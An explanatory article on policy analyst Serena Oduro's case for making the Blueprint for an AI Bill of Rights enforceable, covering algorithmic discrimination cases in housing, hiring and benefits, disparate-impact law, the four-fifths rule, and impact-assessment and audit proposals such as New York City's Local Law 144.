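# Serena Oduro's case for the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and enforceable civil-rights protections

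## Who Serena Oduro is and what the Blueprint says

Serena Oduro is policy manager at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies the social effects of automation and artificial intelligence (AI). Much of her work concerns automated decision systems, which make or help make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, house or pay a benefit. In 2022 and 2023 she and several co-authors argued that US policy on these systems should rest on civil-rights protections. Their 2023 texts add that the government should build on its existing *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (the Blueprint). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published it in October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five principles for automated systems but has no legal force, so much of the argument concerns how to make such principles legally enforceable.

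### Career and writings

Oduro has a history degree from Seattle University. She was technology equity fellow at the Greenlining Institute, a racial-justice organisation in California, in 2020–2021. While there, she supported the institute's sponsorship of a state bill, AB 13, according to Tech Policy Press's contributor page, *Serena Oduro*. The bill would have promoted oversight of high-risk automated decision systems through the state's purchasing rules, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021). It stalled in the state Senate in August 2021.

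Oduro's first title at Data & Society seems to have been policy research analyst, though the evidence is thin, coming from The Org's *Serena Oduro*, a page on a website that collects organisation charts. By July 2023 she was signing documents as senior policy analyst. According to an earlier Data & Society biography, *Serena Oduro*, in that post she led its involvement in the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and worked on responses to federal agencies' requests for comment. Data & Society's present staff page, *Serena Oduro*, lists her as policy manager in charge of state-level work, the level of government where she started.

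The text most plainly her own is a poetic guide, "Do we need AI or do we need Black Feminisms?" It explores how Black feminism, a tradition of thought that starts from the way racism and sexism act together on Black women, could foster AI that benefits them. *Serena Oduro*, a profile by the Harvard research group metaLAB, announced while she was still at Greenlining that Meatspace Press would publish the guide.

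Her main policy texts all have co-authors. The earliest, *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022), is a journal article from November 2022 that compares four laws and bills, including AB 13, and explains to software developers what each would require of them. Two institutional filings from Data & Society followed in the summer of 2023. *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) was submitted on 12 June to the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had asked how to hold AI systems accountable. The institute's announcement lists Oduro, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf as its authors. *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023) is dated 7 July and signed by Brian J. Chen, Sorelle Friedler and Oduro.

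Both filings state the institute's position, and neither shows who wrote which part. Friedler, one of the three people named on the July filing, had recently worked for OSTP, which published the Blueprint that the filing praises. She had given the opening remarks at a public event on the Blueprint the previous December, and the transcript, Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), lists her as OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy.

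In her later texts, Oduro turns from rights to the role of expertise in policymaking. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a policy brief by Oduro and Kneese (2024), argues that technical tests alone are not enough to govern AI, because a system's performance and harms also depend on who runs it and in what setting. This view, which treats technology, people and institutions as one system, is usually called *sociotechnical*. *Troubling translation* (2025), a journal article that Oduro wrote with Alice Marwick, Charley Johnson and Erie Meyer, uses two case studies to argue that researchers influence policy more by building lasting relationships with officials than by simplifying their findings.

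### From opinion article to Blueprint

The Blueprint began as a *WIRED* article published on 8 October 2021 by Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, and Alondra Nelson, its deputy director for science and society. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) noted that the original Bill of Rights guarded Americans against a powerful new government, and proposed another to guard them against powerful technologies. They suggested four possible rights: to know when and how AI influences a decision that affects one's civil rights; to be free from AI that nobody has carefully audited; to be free from pervasive or discriminatory surveillance; and to have meaningful recourse when an algorithm does harm.

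Lander and Nelson called listing the rights "just a first step" and suggested ways to enforce them. The federal government could refuse to buy products that fail to respect the rights, or require its contractors to use technology that complies, and legislators could fill the remaining gaps.

A year of consultation followed, with six public panel discussions, listening sessions, and a formal request for information on biometrics (technologies that identify people, or infer things about them, from faces, voices or similar traits). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked on the project at OSTP for 15 months, described the process to Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He said part of the year was spent making sure that agencies across the government were comfortable with the text.

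OSTP released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. The principles take up three of its 73 pages. Most of the rest is a technical companion, which gives examples of the harm each principle addresses, lists what people should expect of an automated system, and describes laws or practices that already do something similar. The companion distinguishes the Blueprint from the many lists of AI principles that companies and governments had already issued.

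OSTP used a two-part test to set the Blueprint's scope. The principles apply to a system if it is automated and could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services. The system doesn't have to be AI in any strict sense. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the drafters deliberately chose the term "automated systems" because what counts as AI could change within a month.

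### The five principles, applied to a tenant-screening score

The Blueprint lists tenant-screening algorithms among the systems it should cover. Suppose a company gives everyone who applies for a flat a score out of 100, based on credit files, court records and past addresses, and a landlord rejects anyone who scores below 60.

The first principle is "safe and effective systems", or, as Venkatasubramanian put it, technology should work. The company would consult tenants and housing specialists before launch and test the score in conditions close to real use. It would then compare the results with how well landlords chose tenants without the score, since OSTP treats existing human performance as the minimum. Abandoning the product has to remain an option after testing. Under the companion, a historical link between a record and an outcome does not by itself make the record relevant. The company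 could not count an eviction case that the tenant won just because people with such cases have tended to fall behind on rent. The companion gives extra protection to criminal records and records of past trouble with housing or money. Reusing them in a new setting is acceptable only where the law allows it and the benefits to the people affected outweigh the risks, which is hard to show for a product sold to landlords.

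The next principle, "algorithmic discrimination protections", is the closest to Oduro's own concerns. OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as occurring when automated systems "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people based on ..." or on other grounds, including colour, ethnicity, religion, sex (including pregnancy, gender identity and sexual orientation), disability, age, national origin, genetic information, veteran status and "any other classification protected by law".

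The definition covers the score even if the landlord makes the final decision, because a system need only "contribute" to the discrimination. "Impacts" includes the effects of a formula that is applied identically to everyone but rejects one group far more often, which is roughly what US law calls disparate impact. "Unjustified" allows the company a defence. The definition is also wider than the law, since OSTP wrote that such discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances.

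The company would look for proxies, data that stand in for a protected trait. Past addresses are an obvious candidate, and Lander and Nelson had already warned that mortgage algorithms can pick up race from zip codes. The company would remove any proxy it found, or at least keep it from carrying undue weight. It would compare outcomes across groups before and after launch, try several models and choose the one with the least adverse effect, and justify any remaining disparity in writing. All this requires knowing applicants' race or disability, and a screening company may not have that information. OSTP suggests working from a sample and keeping the demographic data separate from the data used for the score. The findings go into an algorithmic impact assessment, a report that the company should publish "whenever possible".

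The third principle, "Data privacy", could do the most damage to the tenant-screening business. Some of its demands are familiar, such as collecting only what is strictly necessary, asking for consent to specific uses, and letting applicants see and correct their data. But OSTP also treats personal finance and criminal justice as sensitive domains, and the companion says that sensitive data, and data derived from them, should not be sold through data brokerage or other agreements. A score computed from credit files and court records is derived data, so the passage, read literally, rules out selling it. The drafters probably did not mean to abolish tenant screening, since they list it among the systems the principles apply to, but the passage makes no exception for it. The same principle opposes continuous surveillance in housing, which might apply to a service that kept re-scoring tenants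 during the lease.

Under "notice and explanation", an applicant would learn in advance that a score was being used, who designed it and who was relying on it. A rejected applicant would also get an explanation with the decision or soon after, even if the score was only one factor. The explanation must give the actual reasons for the result and suit its purpose, so someone who wants to appeal needs more than a general account of how scoring works. US lenders already have a similar duty when they refuse credit because of a credit report, and OSTP cites it as a model.

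The last principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", would let the applicant opt out of scoring "where appropriate" and have a person assess the application instead. Anyone rejected because of the score could ask a person to review the decision. That reviewer would need training against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output. If the reviewer reversed the decision, the company would have to correct the record, undo the consequences and guard against the same error next time. Speed matters because a successful appeal does little for the applicant once the flat has gone to someone else. OSTP asks for stronger human oversight in sensitive domains and names criminal justice, employment, education and health, but not housing. The list is open-ended, so a tenant could argue that it includes housing, an argument a job applicant does not need to make because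 employment is already named.

### Legal status

None of this gives the rejected tenant grounds to sue. The disclaimer on the Blueprint's second page calls it "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint creates no enforceable right against the government or anyone else, does not change how anyone should read an existing statute, and does not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including policing and intelligence work. Lander and Nelson had suggested that the federal government could refuse to buy offending products, but the document that came out of their proposal is not binding guidance even for federal agencies.

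Existing civil-rights statutes still apply to a landlord who discriminates by algorithm. OSTP notes that the Constitution or existing statutes already require some of the protections the Blueprint describes, and concedes that others would need new laws. For the tenant, the Blueprint therefore mostly adds protections that no one can yet enforce, such as testing before launch, published assessments and a human reviewer.

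### Janet Haven's reading

Janet Haven, Data & Society's executive director, published a response, *How to Read the White House's Blueprint*, on the day of release. Haven (2022) accepted that the document was neither a law nor a regulatory framework, and adopted its description of itself as a "national values statement". She thought it was important because of its language. Other approaches to AI were framed in terms of trust, safety, ethics or responsibility, which were all open to interpretation, whereas the Blueprint used the vocabulary of American civil-rights law and so presented AI governance as a civil-rights issue. She also welcomed its claim that communities, as well as individuals, deserve protection and redress.

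Haven distinguished transparency from accountability, a distinction that matters for everything Oduro later asks for in her filings. Transparency means that people can find out when and how somebody has used a system on them, and accountability means that they can then seek redress and get the system changed. Haven found transparency in the Blueprint under notice and explanation, and accountability under human alternatives.

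Oduro had a stake in the Blueprint. Her institute had sent OSTP a comment during the consultation, and Haven pointed out that the Blueprint adopted one of the institute's recommendations and cited its work on algorithmic impact assessments. But Oduro read the disclaimer shrewdly. She guessed from its length that there had been a line-by-line negotiation with agencies and others who wanted fewer limits. Venkatasubramanian's account of the drafting, a week later, is consistent with that guess but does not fully confirm it.

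Later that month, in *AI Bill of Rights*, an opinion piece for the news site Context, Haven answered critics who said the document was unenforceable. She replied that many articles of the original Bill of Rights were not enforceable either when first drafted. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those drafts went to Congress and then to the states for ratification, and the Blueprint had no such process ahead of it. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution made a more modest case to Hendrix. He said that people had good reason to be tired of AI ethics statements but that one from the White House was different, and that the Trump administration had done considerable work on AI without ever putting civil liberties at the centre.

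Haven also saw "notable voids" on law enforcement and defence, and too little specific direction for protecting workers, especially those in low-paid jobs under algorithmic management.

The filings Oduro co-wrote the following summer return to these points. In June 2023, Data & Society told NTIA that the rights in the Blueprint "can only be actionable within an algorithmic accountability regime", one in which developers test systems for known harms before release and the public can read the results. In July, Chen, Friedler and Oduro called the Blueprint "a landmark framework" and urged the White House to apply it across the federal government. They included a section on workers and asked that the coming federal guidance on AI cover every agency, with no exception for law enforcement.

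## Discrimination in housing, employment and public benefits

In a June 2023 comment to NTIA that Oduro co-wrote, Data & Society said that AI systems were already "inflicting serious harm", citing as one example Americans who had lost public benefits because of "biased and error-prone automated decision systems". It added that lawsuits, the ordinary remedy, work badly against software. Developers can withhold their models and training data as trade secrets, and automation bias makes it harder to dispute a computer's output. Many victims also cannot find out how an algorithm led to a police stop or a refusal of benefits, so they don't know what to contest.

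Oduro, Singh and Metcalf gave this diagnosis one paragraph and said little about how bias enters algorithmic systems. The Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021), by Vinhcent Le and Gissela Moya, gives a fuller account. Le and Moya attribute the bias mostly to choices that developers and their customers make, and seldom to any wish to discriminate.

One such choice is what to predict. A hospital system ranked patients by their predicted future cost to find those who needed extra care. White patients typically use more health care, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white one to qualify for the same help. The model was a sound predictor of cost, but the hospital used it to measure need. Another choice is which data to learn from. In 2014 Amazon began building a tool to rate résumés and trained it on ten years of applications, most of them probably from men. The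 tool did not use gender as a variable, but it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and Amazon dropped the project after failing to fix it.

### Housing: CrimSAFE

Criminal records also carry past bias into new decisions, because police arrest Black and Latino Americans at higher rates. CoreLogic, a property-data company, sold landlords CrimSAFE, which searched those records and recommended whether to accept an applicant. In one case it stopped a mother from moving her disabled son into her home because of his 2014 shoplifting arrest, which had not led to a conviction. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, alleging that CrimSAFE illegally screened out Black and Latino applicants at a disproportionate rate.

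One problem was that CoreLogic's CrimSAFE put some traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism and property damage, as Karpinski (2025) explains in *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs*. A landlord who wanted to exclude vandals therefore had to exclude drivers who had been in those accidents too. CoreLogic conceded that the accidents had no bearing on whether someone would be a good tenant.

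Landlords also seem reluctant to look beyond the screening score. Karpinski cites an experiment by the researcher Wonyoung So, using simulated screening reports, in which landlords relied mainly on the score even though the underlying data often showed details such as a court's dismissal of a charge or an eviction suit. This is better evidence that people defer to machines than anything in the NTIA comment.

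In July 2023, a district court judge ruled against the plaintiffs on their fair-housing claims, reasoning that landlords, not CoreLogic, decided whom to turn away. The plaintiffs appealed, and the Biden administration filed a brief supporting them. The appeal was still pending when Karpinski wrote in July 2025.

### Employment: Mobley v. Workday

Workday, which sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations, relies on much the same defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the company in 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none. He and the other plaintiffs allege that its AI discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday says the claims are false, its technology assesses only qualifications, and its customers make the hiring decisions.

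Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case against Workday in 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group suit that people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have joined. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in work history, but dismissed a claim concerning Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

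The dispute is now about whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed their request to represent nationwide classes of applicants and asked Lin to break up the age collective (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

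Workday's two filings illustrate the obstacles that Data & Society described. Members of the collective must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Applicants can hardly supply that evidence when they saw only a rejection or got no reply. The data from discovery contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Each employer switches on and configures the features for itself, so Workday says a court could assess its role only job by job.

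Workday says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that holds up, the applicants' experiences alone are weak evidence about the AI. But the Blueprint proposes a duty to tell people when software has scored them, which would have settled who belongs in the collective action before anyone sued. Experts quoted by Claims Journal think so few such cases exist partly because applicants don't know about the software.

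### Public benefits: MiDAS

The NTIA comment's sentence on lost benefits cites an article in the Markup, an investigative technology news outlet, about a seven-year struggle over an "out-of-control algorithm" (note 10). The algorithm was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in 2013 and used to accuse more than 40,000 people of fraud over the next two years.

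MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a claimant's data as possible fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. It also created discrepancies, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), because it averaged a person's income instead of using individual paycheques. If a woman earned $6,000 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income after that, averaging would show her earning about $460 a week for the whole quarter. She would appear to have lied about her income in the weeks when she claimed benefits.

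The agency demanded roughly five times what people had received. Some of the accused declared bankruptcy or lost their homes. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman named Colvin who had been eligible for her benefits and didn't understand why the state was charging her. The agency had not released details of the algorithm when Undark reported her case. A later state review of 22,000 fraud cases found that 93% involved no fraud.

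In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement of the class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, notes that the plaintiffs were to get back more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly claimed. The Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, which left 8,205 eligible, and 3,206 of them filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. Those who filed were about 8% of the 40,000.

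MiDAS is an odd example of bias. Le and Moya of the Greenlining Institute found no evidence that it was wrong more often about Black claimants than white ones, or about women than men, and they were reluctant to call it biased. It was certainly error-prone, and its errors affected people who had just lost their jobs, but a law against discrimination would have done little for them. The *Bauserman* plaintiffs relied on due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property. Their case supports the Blueprint's provisions on testing, explanation and human review far better than it supports the one on discrimination.

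Michigan has since started using AI in another benefits programme, food aid. In March 2026 a state official told legislators that an AI tool was helping staff check cases for payment errors. The state says staff still make every decision. A new federal law makes states pay a share of food-aid costs based on their error rates. Daily Press points out that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error, so states have a financial reason to look harder for overpayments than for people they have wrongly refused.

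### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means acting from a discriminatory motive or basing a decision on a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a protected group, even without a discriminatory motive. For example, an employer who hires only people over six feet tall will reject most women, and can be liable unless the job requires that height.

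In a disparate-impact employment case, the plaintiff must first identify a specific practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This framework suits cases about algorithms because the plaintiff does not have to prove a discriminatory motive, which is rarely possible in such cases, but the plaintiff still needs data to show that the practice causes a disparity.

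The four-fifths rule is a rough test that federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help them decide which selection procedures deserved attention. Under the rule, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer's software passes 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is about 67% of the rate for white applicants, so it falls below the threshold. It would have to reach 48% to meet it.

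Now suppose that another employer has 10,000 applicants from each group and its software passes 50% of one and 42% of the other. The ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule, yet the software has passed 800 more people from the first group than from the second. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, which is about eleven times the standard error (the typical size of a random fluctuation). The rule can also flag a gap that is due to luck. If the first employer had only ten applicants from each group, its rates would mean six people against four, which could easily be chance. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance and the size of the gap, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still be sued.

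Software developers have often treated the rule as if it were the law. In their 2022 article, Oduro and colleagues observed that it had become the dominant model of discrimination in algorithmic fairness research, open-source tools and technology companies, despite having no clear empirical basis. They thought it was appealing because it turns discrimination into a problem that statistical techniques can fix fairly easily.

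### What the statistics leave out

Their deeper objection is that such tests usually treat race as a fixed attribute of each person. Oduro and colleagues, drawing on work by Alex Hanna and others, hold that race is a social construct that institutions and history have made and continue to make. Developers who forget this may conclude that a system cannot be racist once they have deleted the race column from its data. Amazon's tool, which was biased against women even though it had no gender column, shows why that is wrong. The United States, Europe and Brazil also understand race in ways that may be incompatible, so a company operating in all three may not be able to rely on a single measurement.

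Statistical tests also focus attention on the software rather than the reasons for using it. A screening company could adjust CrimSAFE until the ratio for Black applicants rose above 0.8 without anyone asking why arrest records differ by race or whether a landlord should see them. Oduro and colleagues want developers to consult the affected groups, who may identify harms that fit no statistical category. But they admit that a group the law does not yet recognise may have to win recognition before it can get justice.

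One objection is that courts and engineers need something they can measure. A judge can order a company to stop using a test that rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, but can't order it to take account of the social construction of race. Le and Moya suggest that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager can lie about why he rejected someone, but a court with access to the algorithm, its training data and the outcome it is meant to predict could see which factors counted and how the designers traded accuracy or profit against fairness.

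Research that depends on data about race can also produce findings that critics of AI might not expect. Le and Moya cite a University of California, Berkeley, study that estimated that mortgage lenders overcharged Black and Latino borrowers by $765 million a year, but that online lenders using algorithms overcharged them less than traditional lenders did. Another study they mention attributes the differences in interest rates to rebates and other pricing options. They also describe an experiment in which a college-admissions algorithm with access to applicants' race admitted twice as many Black students as a race-blind one, without lowering the predicted grades of the class.

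The reply seems right about what a court should do. Oduro and colleagues don't propose a replacement for the statistical tests, and they say that developers, lawyers, policymakers and affected communities still have to work out how to measure discrimination well. Their criticism is stronger when applied to earlier decisions about what a system should predict and whether to build it. The Workday case partly supports both sides, because the missing age data didn't make the software fair but made the plaintiffs' claim harder to prove.

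### Black Women Best

Oduro wrote the essay *Are we in a Burning House?* while she was a research analyst at Data & Society, and it was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. To answer the question of whom a system should serve, she borrows a principle called Black Women Best from the economist Janelle Jones. Jones argued that economic policy should make Black women central beneficiaries, because policies that claim to be race-neutral tend to leave them worst off. Oduro notes that Black women's employment recovered least after the first shock of the COVID-19 pandemic. Policies that work for them would also undo rules that hurt many other people.

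To apply this to AI, Oduro talked with four Black women and received a written statement from a fifth. She presented them as thinkers whose ideas should shape policy, and objected to treating Black women merely as data points. She traced this method to her poetic guide and quoted a stanza in which she imagines AI made by Black hands and Black dreams. In it, she also says she will believe in AI when she can sit at a table and gush about it with her mother, sister and aunts.

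The title comes from one of the women, Chibundo Anwuli Egwuatu, who asked whether AI was a burning house. Oduro's conclusions are more radical than anything in the later filings. Facial recognition makes more errors on dark-skinned women, and a common remedy is to collect more pictures of them. Oduro rejects this remedy because police and others use the technology disproportionately against Black communities, and they would use a more accurate version the same way. She would ban or limit facial recognition. Data & Society made a milder version of this argument in its NTIA comment, where it wanted researchers to ask "whether a given technology is appropriate in the first place".

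A hypothetical example shows the practical case for Oduro's starting point. If an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) and selects 32% of the Black women and 50% of everyone else, the selection rate is 41% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.82. The ratio of women's rate to men's is the same. Both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule, although the rate for Black women is only 0.64 of the rate for each other group. Testing race and sex separately misses this disparity, and courts have made the same mistake. Oduro cites a 1989 article by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, which discusses a judge's refusal to let Black women combine race and sex in a single claim against General Motors.

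Black Women Best is harder to use as a rule for regulators. Oduro does not say how an official would determine whether a hiring tool meets the standard, or what should happen when Black women disagree about the tool. A system that serves Black women well also may not serve everyone else. If software rejects an older white man because of his age, the principle might not help him. It works better as a way to decide whom to consult and where to look for harm first.

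### The federal retreat

In 2023 Data & Society told NTIA that "existing regulations must be the foundation for new policies". The federal government has since weakened that foundation. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law or regulation to the extent that it imposes disparate-impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints of job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending charges based on disparate impact alone by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers programmes receiving federal money.

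An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants and tenants can still sue over disparate impact. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. Lin's rulings of May 2025 and June 2026 came after the order, and the California claims against Workday do not depend on federal law.

However, enforcement now depends more on private plaintiffs, who have a harder time getting evidence. The EEOC can demand an employer's records while it investigates a complaint, but a rejected applicant must sue and survive a motion to dismiss before seeing any. The opacity that Oduro and her co-authors complained of therefore matters more now than when they wrote. Housing plaintiffs can also no longer expect the kind of federal support that the CoreLogic plaintiffs received on appeal.

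Public benefits are the most exposed of the three areas because private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. The Supreme Court ruled this in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), which left enforcement to federal agencies. Other departments have their own versions of those regulations, but the 2025 order applies to them too. A claimant who suspects that a state's software wrongly rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, but who cannot prove intent, therefore cannot bring a disparate-impact suit under Title VI and has little prospect of a federal agency bringing one.

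## Audits, impact assessments and public disclosure

In their NTIA comment of 12 June 2023, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf proposed that developers record how their systems are likely to affect people. A federal agency would oversee the process, and the public could read much of the result. These records would provide, in advance, the evidence that victims of automated decisions usually lack.

### Three ways to examine a hiring tool

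The comment defines "audit", "impact assessment" and "certification" separately, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose a hospital chain buys software that ranks applicants for care assistant jobs, and the vendor claims that highly ranked applicants are more likely to stay for a year.

An audit tests whether the software works as claimed or as a standard requires. The auditor would compare the software's rankings with how long past recruits stayed, and might check the selection rates for each race and sex against the four-fifths rule. Data & Society regarded audits as largely technical exercises, useful mainly to the people building the product.

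An impact assessment covers the software's effects on people, communities and the environment. The assessors would talk to applicants and staff. They might learn that the software marks people down for gaps in their work history, and that many of those people had left work to look after a relative, which is good preparation for the job. The software could still pass its audit, because people with gaps may leave the job sooner. The assessors could also ask whether the chain should rank applicants at all if its care assistants are leaving because of low pay.

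In certification, an independent body states that a system has met published criteria. The chain could announce that it will buy only certified products, so vendors would know in advance what to build and the chain would not have to investigate each product. But a certificate's usefulness depends on its criteria, and one based on the four-fifths rule would not help the applicants who had been caring for relatives.

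Under Data & Society's definitions, comparing selection rates by race is an audit because it checks results against a fixed standard. But it also measures something that happens to people, which sounds like an impact assessment, so the boundary between audits and impact assessments is less clear than the definitions suggest.

### From trigger to courtroom

The impact assessment process would begin with what Data & Society called a "catalyzing event". The idea was based on the National Environmental Policy Act, under which federal funding for a development can trigger an environmental review. For software, the trigger might be a developer's internal evaluation of a model, or a company building the model into a product with a specific use. The trigger has to come while the design can still change. Companies may complete a privacy impact assessment at any point before launch, and critics worry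 that they often do so too late to alter anything.

The developer would then document the model and its training data. Once the model was part of a product, the developer would also document how the product performs in use and whom it could affect. Developers tend to define the intended use narrowly, so the care-assistant vendor might test its software only on applicants in one city. Publishing the test would at least let outsiders object that it was inadequate.

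Next, the developer would submit the documents, or a summary, to a federal agency, perhaps through an organisation that specialises in checking AI systems. The agency would require substantial consultation with people the system might affect. It would make the developer address any harm that a change in design or deployment could reduce. For example, the vendor might have to stop counting gaps in work history.

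The agency would publish parts of the documentation. Data & Society wanted the rules to specify from the start who may see the reports, the supporting evidence and the records of the procedure, because a company that can choose what to disclose may withhold whatever makes it look bad. Workers and communities could then challenge in court whether the developer had followed the process properly.

Developers would audit their own systems during development, outside auditors would check them before release, and independent researchers would test them afterwards, since predictions made before launch can be wrong.

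The proposal goes further than US environmental law, which requires agencies to study a project's consequences but not to choose the least harmful option. But the comment names no agency and sets no penalties. It also doesn't give any agency the power to reject a system whose harm couldn't be fixed by redesign, which is odd because its authors also wanted researchers to ask whether a technology is appropriate at all.

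### Why the Blueprint would need this system

Data & Society claims that people can use the Blueprint's rights only within such a system, because a right to freedom from algorithmic discrimination is of little use to an applicant who cannot learn how the software treats different groups.

A published assessment is not always necessary to win redress. People accused of fraud through Michigan's MiDAS system won a settlement without one by relying on constitutional due process. But that settlement came more than ten years after the state introduced the system, and due process does not bind private employers. Publishing an assessment would not be enough by itself, because a rejected applicant would still need a statute that forbids what the assessment revealed.

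Data & Society also warned that industry could capture the process. A regulator that deals only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure harm. Nominally independent auditors may soften their findings to keep a good reputation with the companies that might hire them, or with regulators friendly to those companies. Data & Society suggested other funding sources, such as pooled money, and insisted that people must be able to describe harms in their own terms. Checklists and closed questions for developers would miss harms that nobody had thought to list.

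### Four measures compared

In a 2022 article, Oduro and colleagues compared four measures that would require assessments of automated systems. Only two have become law.

| Measure | Who assesses | What is disclosed | Who enforces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Companies using or developing systems for critical decisions | Summary reports in a public repository, plus annual overviews | Federal Trade Commission | Never passed; sponsors reintroduced it in 2023 and 2025 |
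| California's AB 13 | Companies bidding for state contracts | An impact assessment submitted with the bid | State government, through purchasing | Stalled in August 2021; never became law |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers, through an independent auditor | A summary of the audit, and notice to applicants | City consumer and worker agency | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | An entry in a public database for most high-risk systems | Mainly national authorities | Law since August 2024, with duties phased in |

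The Algorithmic Accountability Act comes closest to the NTIA proposal. It would make companies consult affected groups or their advocates unless that was prohibitively difficult, and the article described this as a chance to find discrimination that statistics miss. A broader privacy bill with similar assessment duties seemed to have much more support in 2022, but it did not pass either. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* still described states and cities as working out their own approaches without comprehensive national legislation.

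AB 13 relied on the state's buying power, so it affected only vendors that wanted to sell to California. It encouraged bidders to explain what a system could and could not do, report earlier tests, and describe any disparate impact it might have on protected classes.

Oduro and colleagues analysed the EU AI Act when it was still a proposal, and cited critics who thought it gave too little attention to affected communities. The final Act partly addresses this criticism by requiring public bodies and some private organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, though this duty does not cover most private employers. Oduro and colleagues also pointed out that European limits on collecting data about race would make discrimination hard to measure. The final Act allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.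 Its main duties for hiring tools were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### New York City's law in practice

Local Law 144 is the only one of the three American measures that anyone can test in practice. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate how often the tool selects people of each race and sex. The employer must also post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no minimum standard for the results, so an employer may publish very unequal selection rates and keep using the tool.

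The audit requirement covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer must commission an audit if a software score counts for 40% of its decision and an interview and a written test count for 30% each. If the interview counts for 40% and the same software's score for 30%, the employer doesn't need an audit, provided the score never overrules other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them.

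*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how employers had responded. Metcalf co-wrote both this paper and the NTIA comment. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers to correct any errors. They counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers with openings in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

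These low figures do not prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about lower-paid work. The students also could not see notices sent only to applicants.

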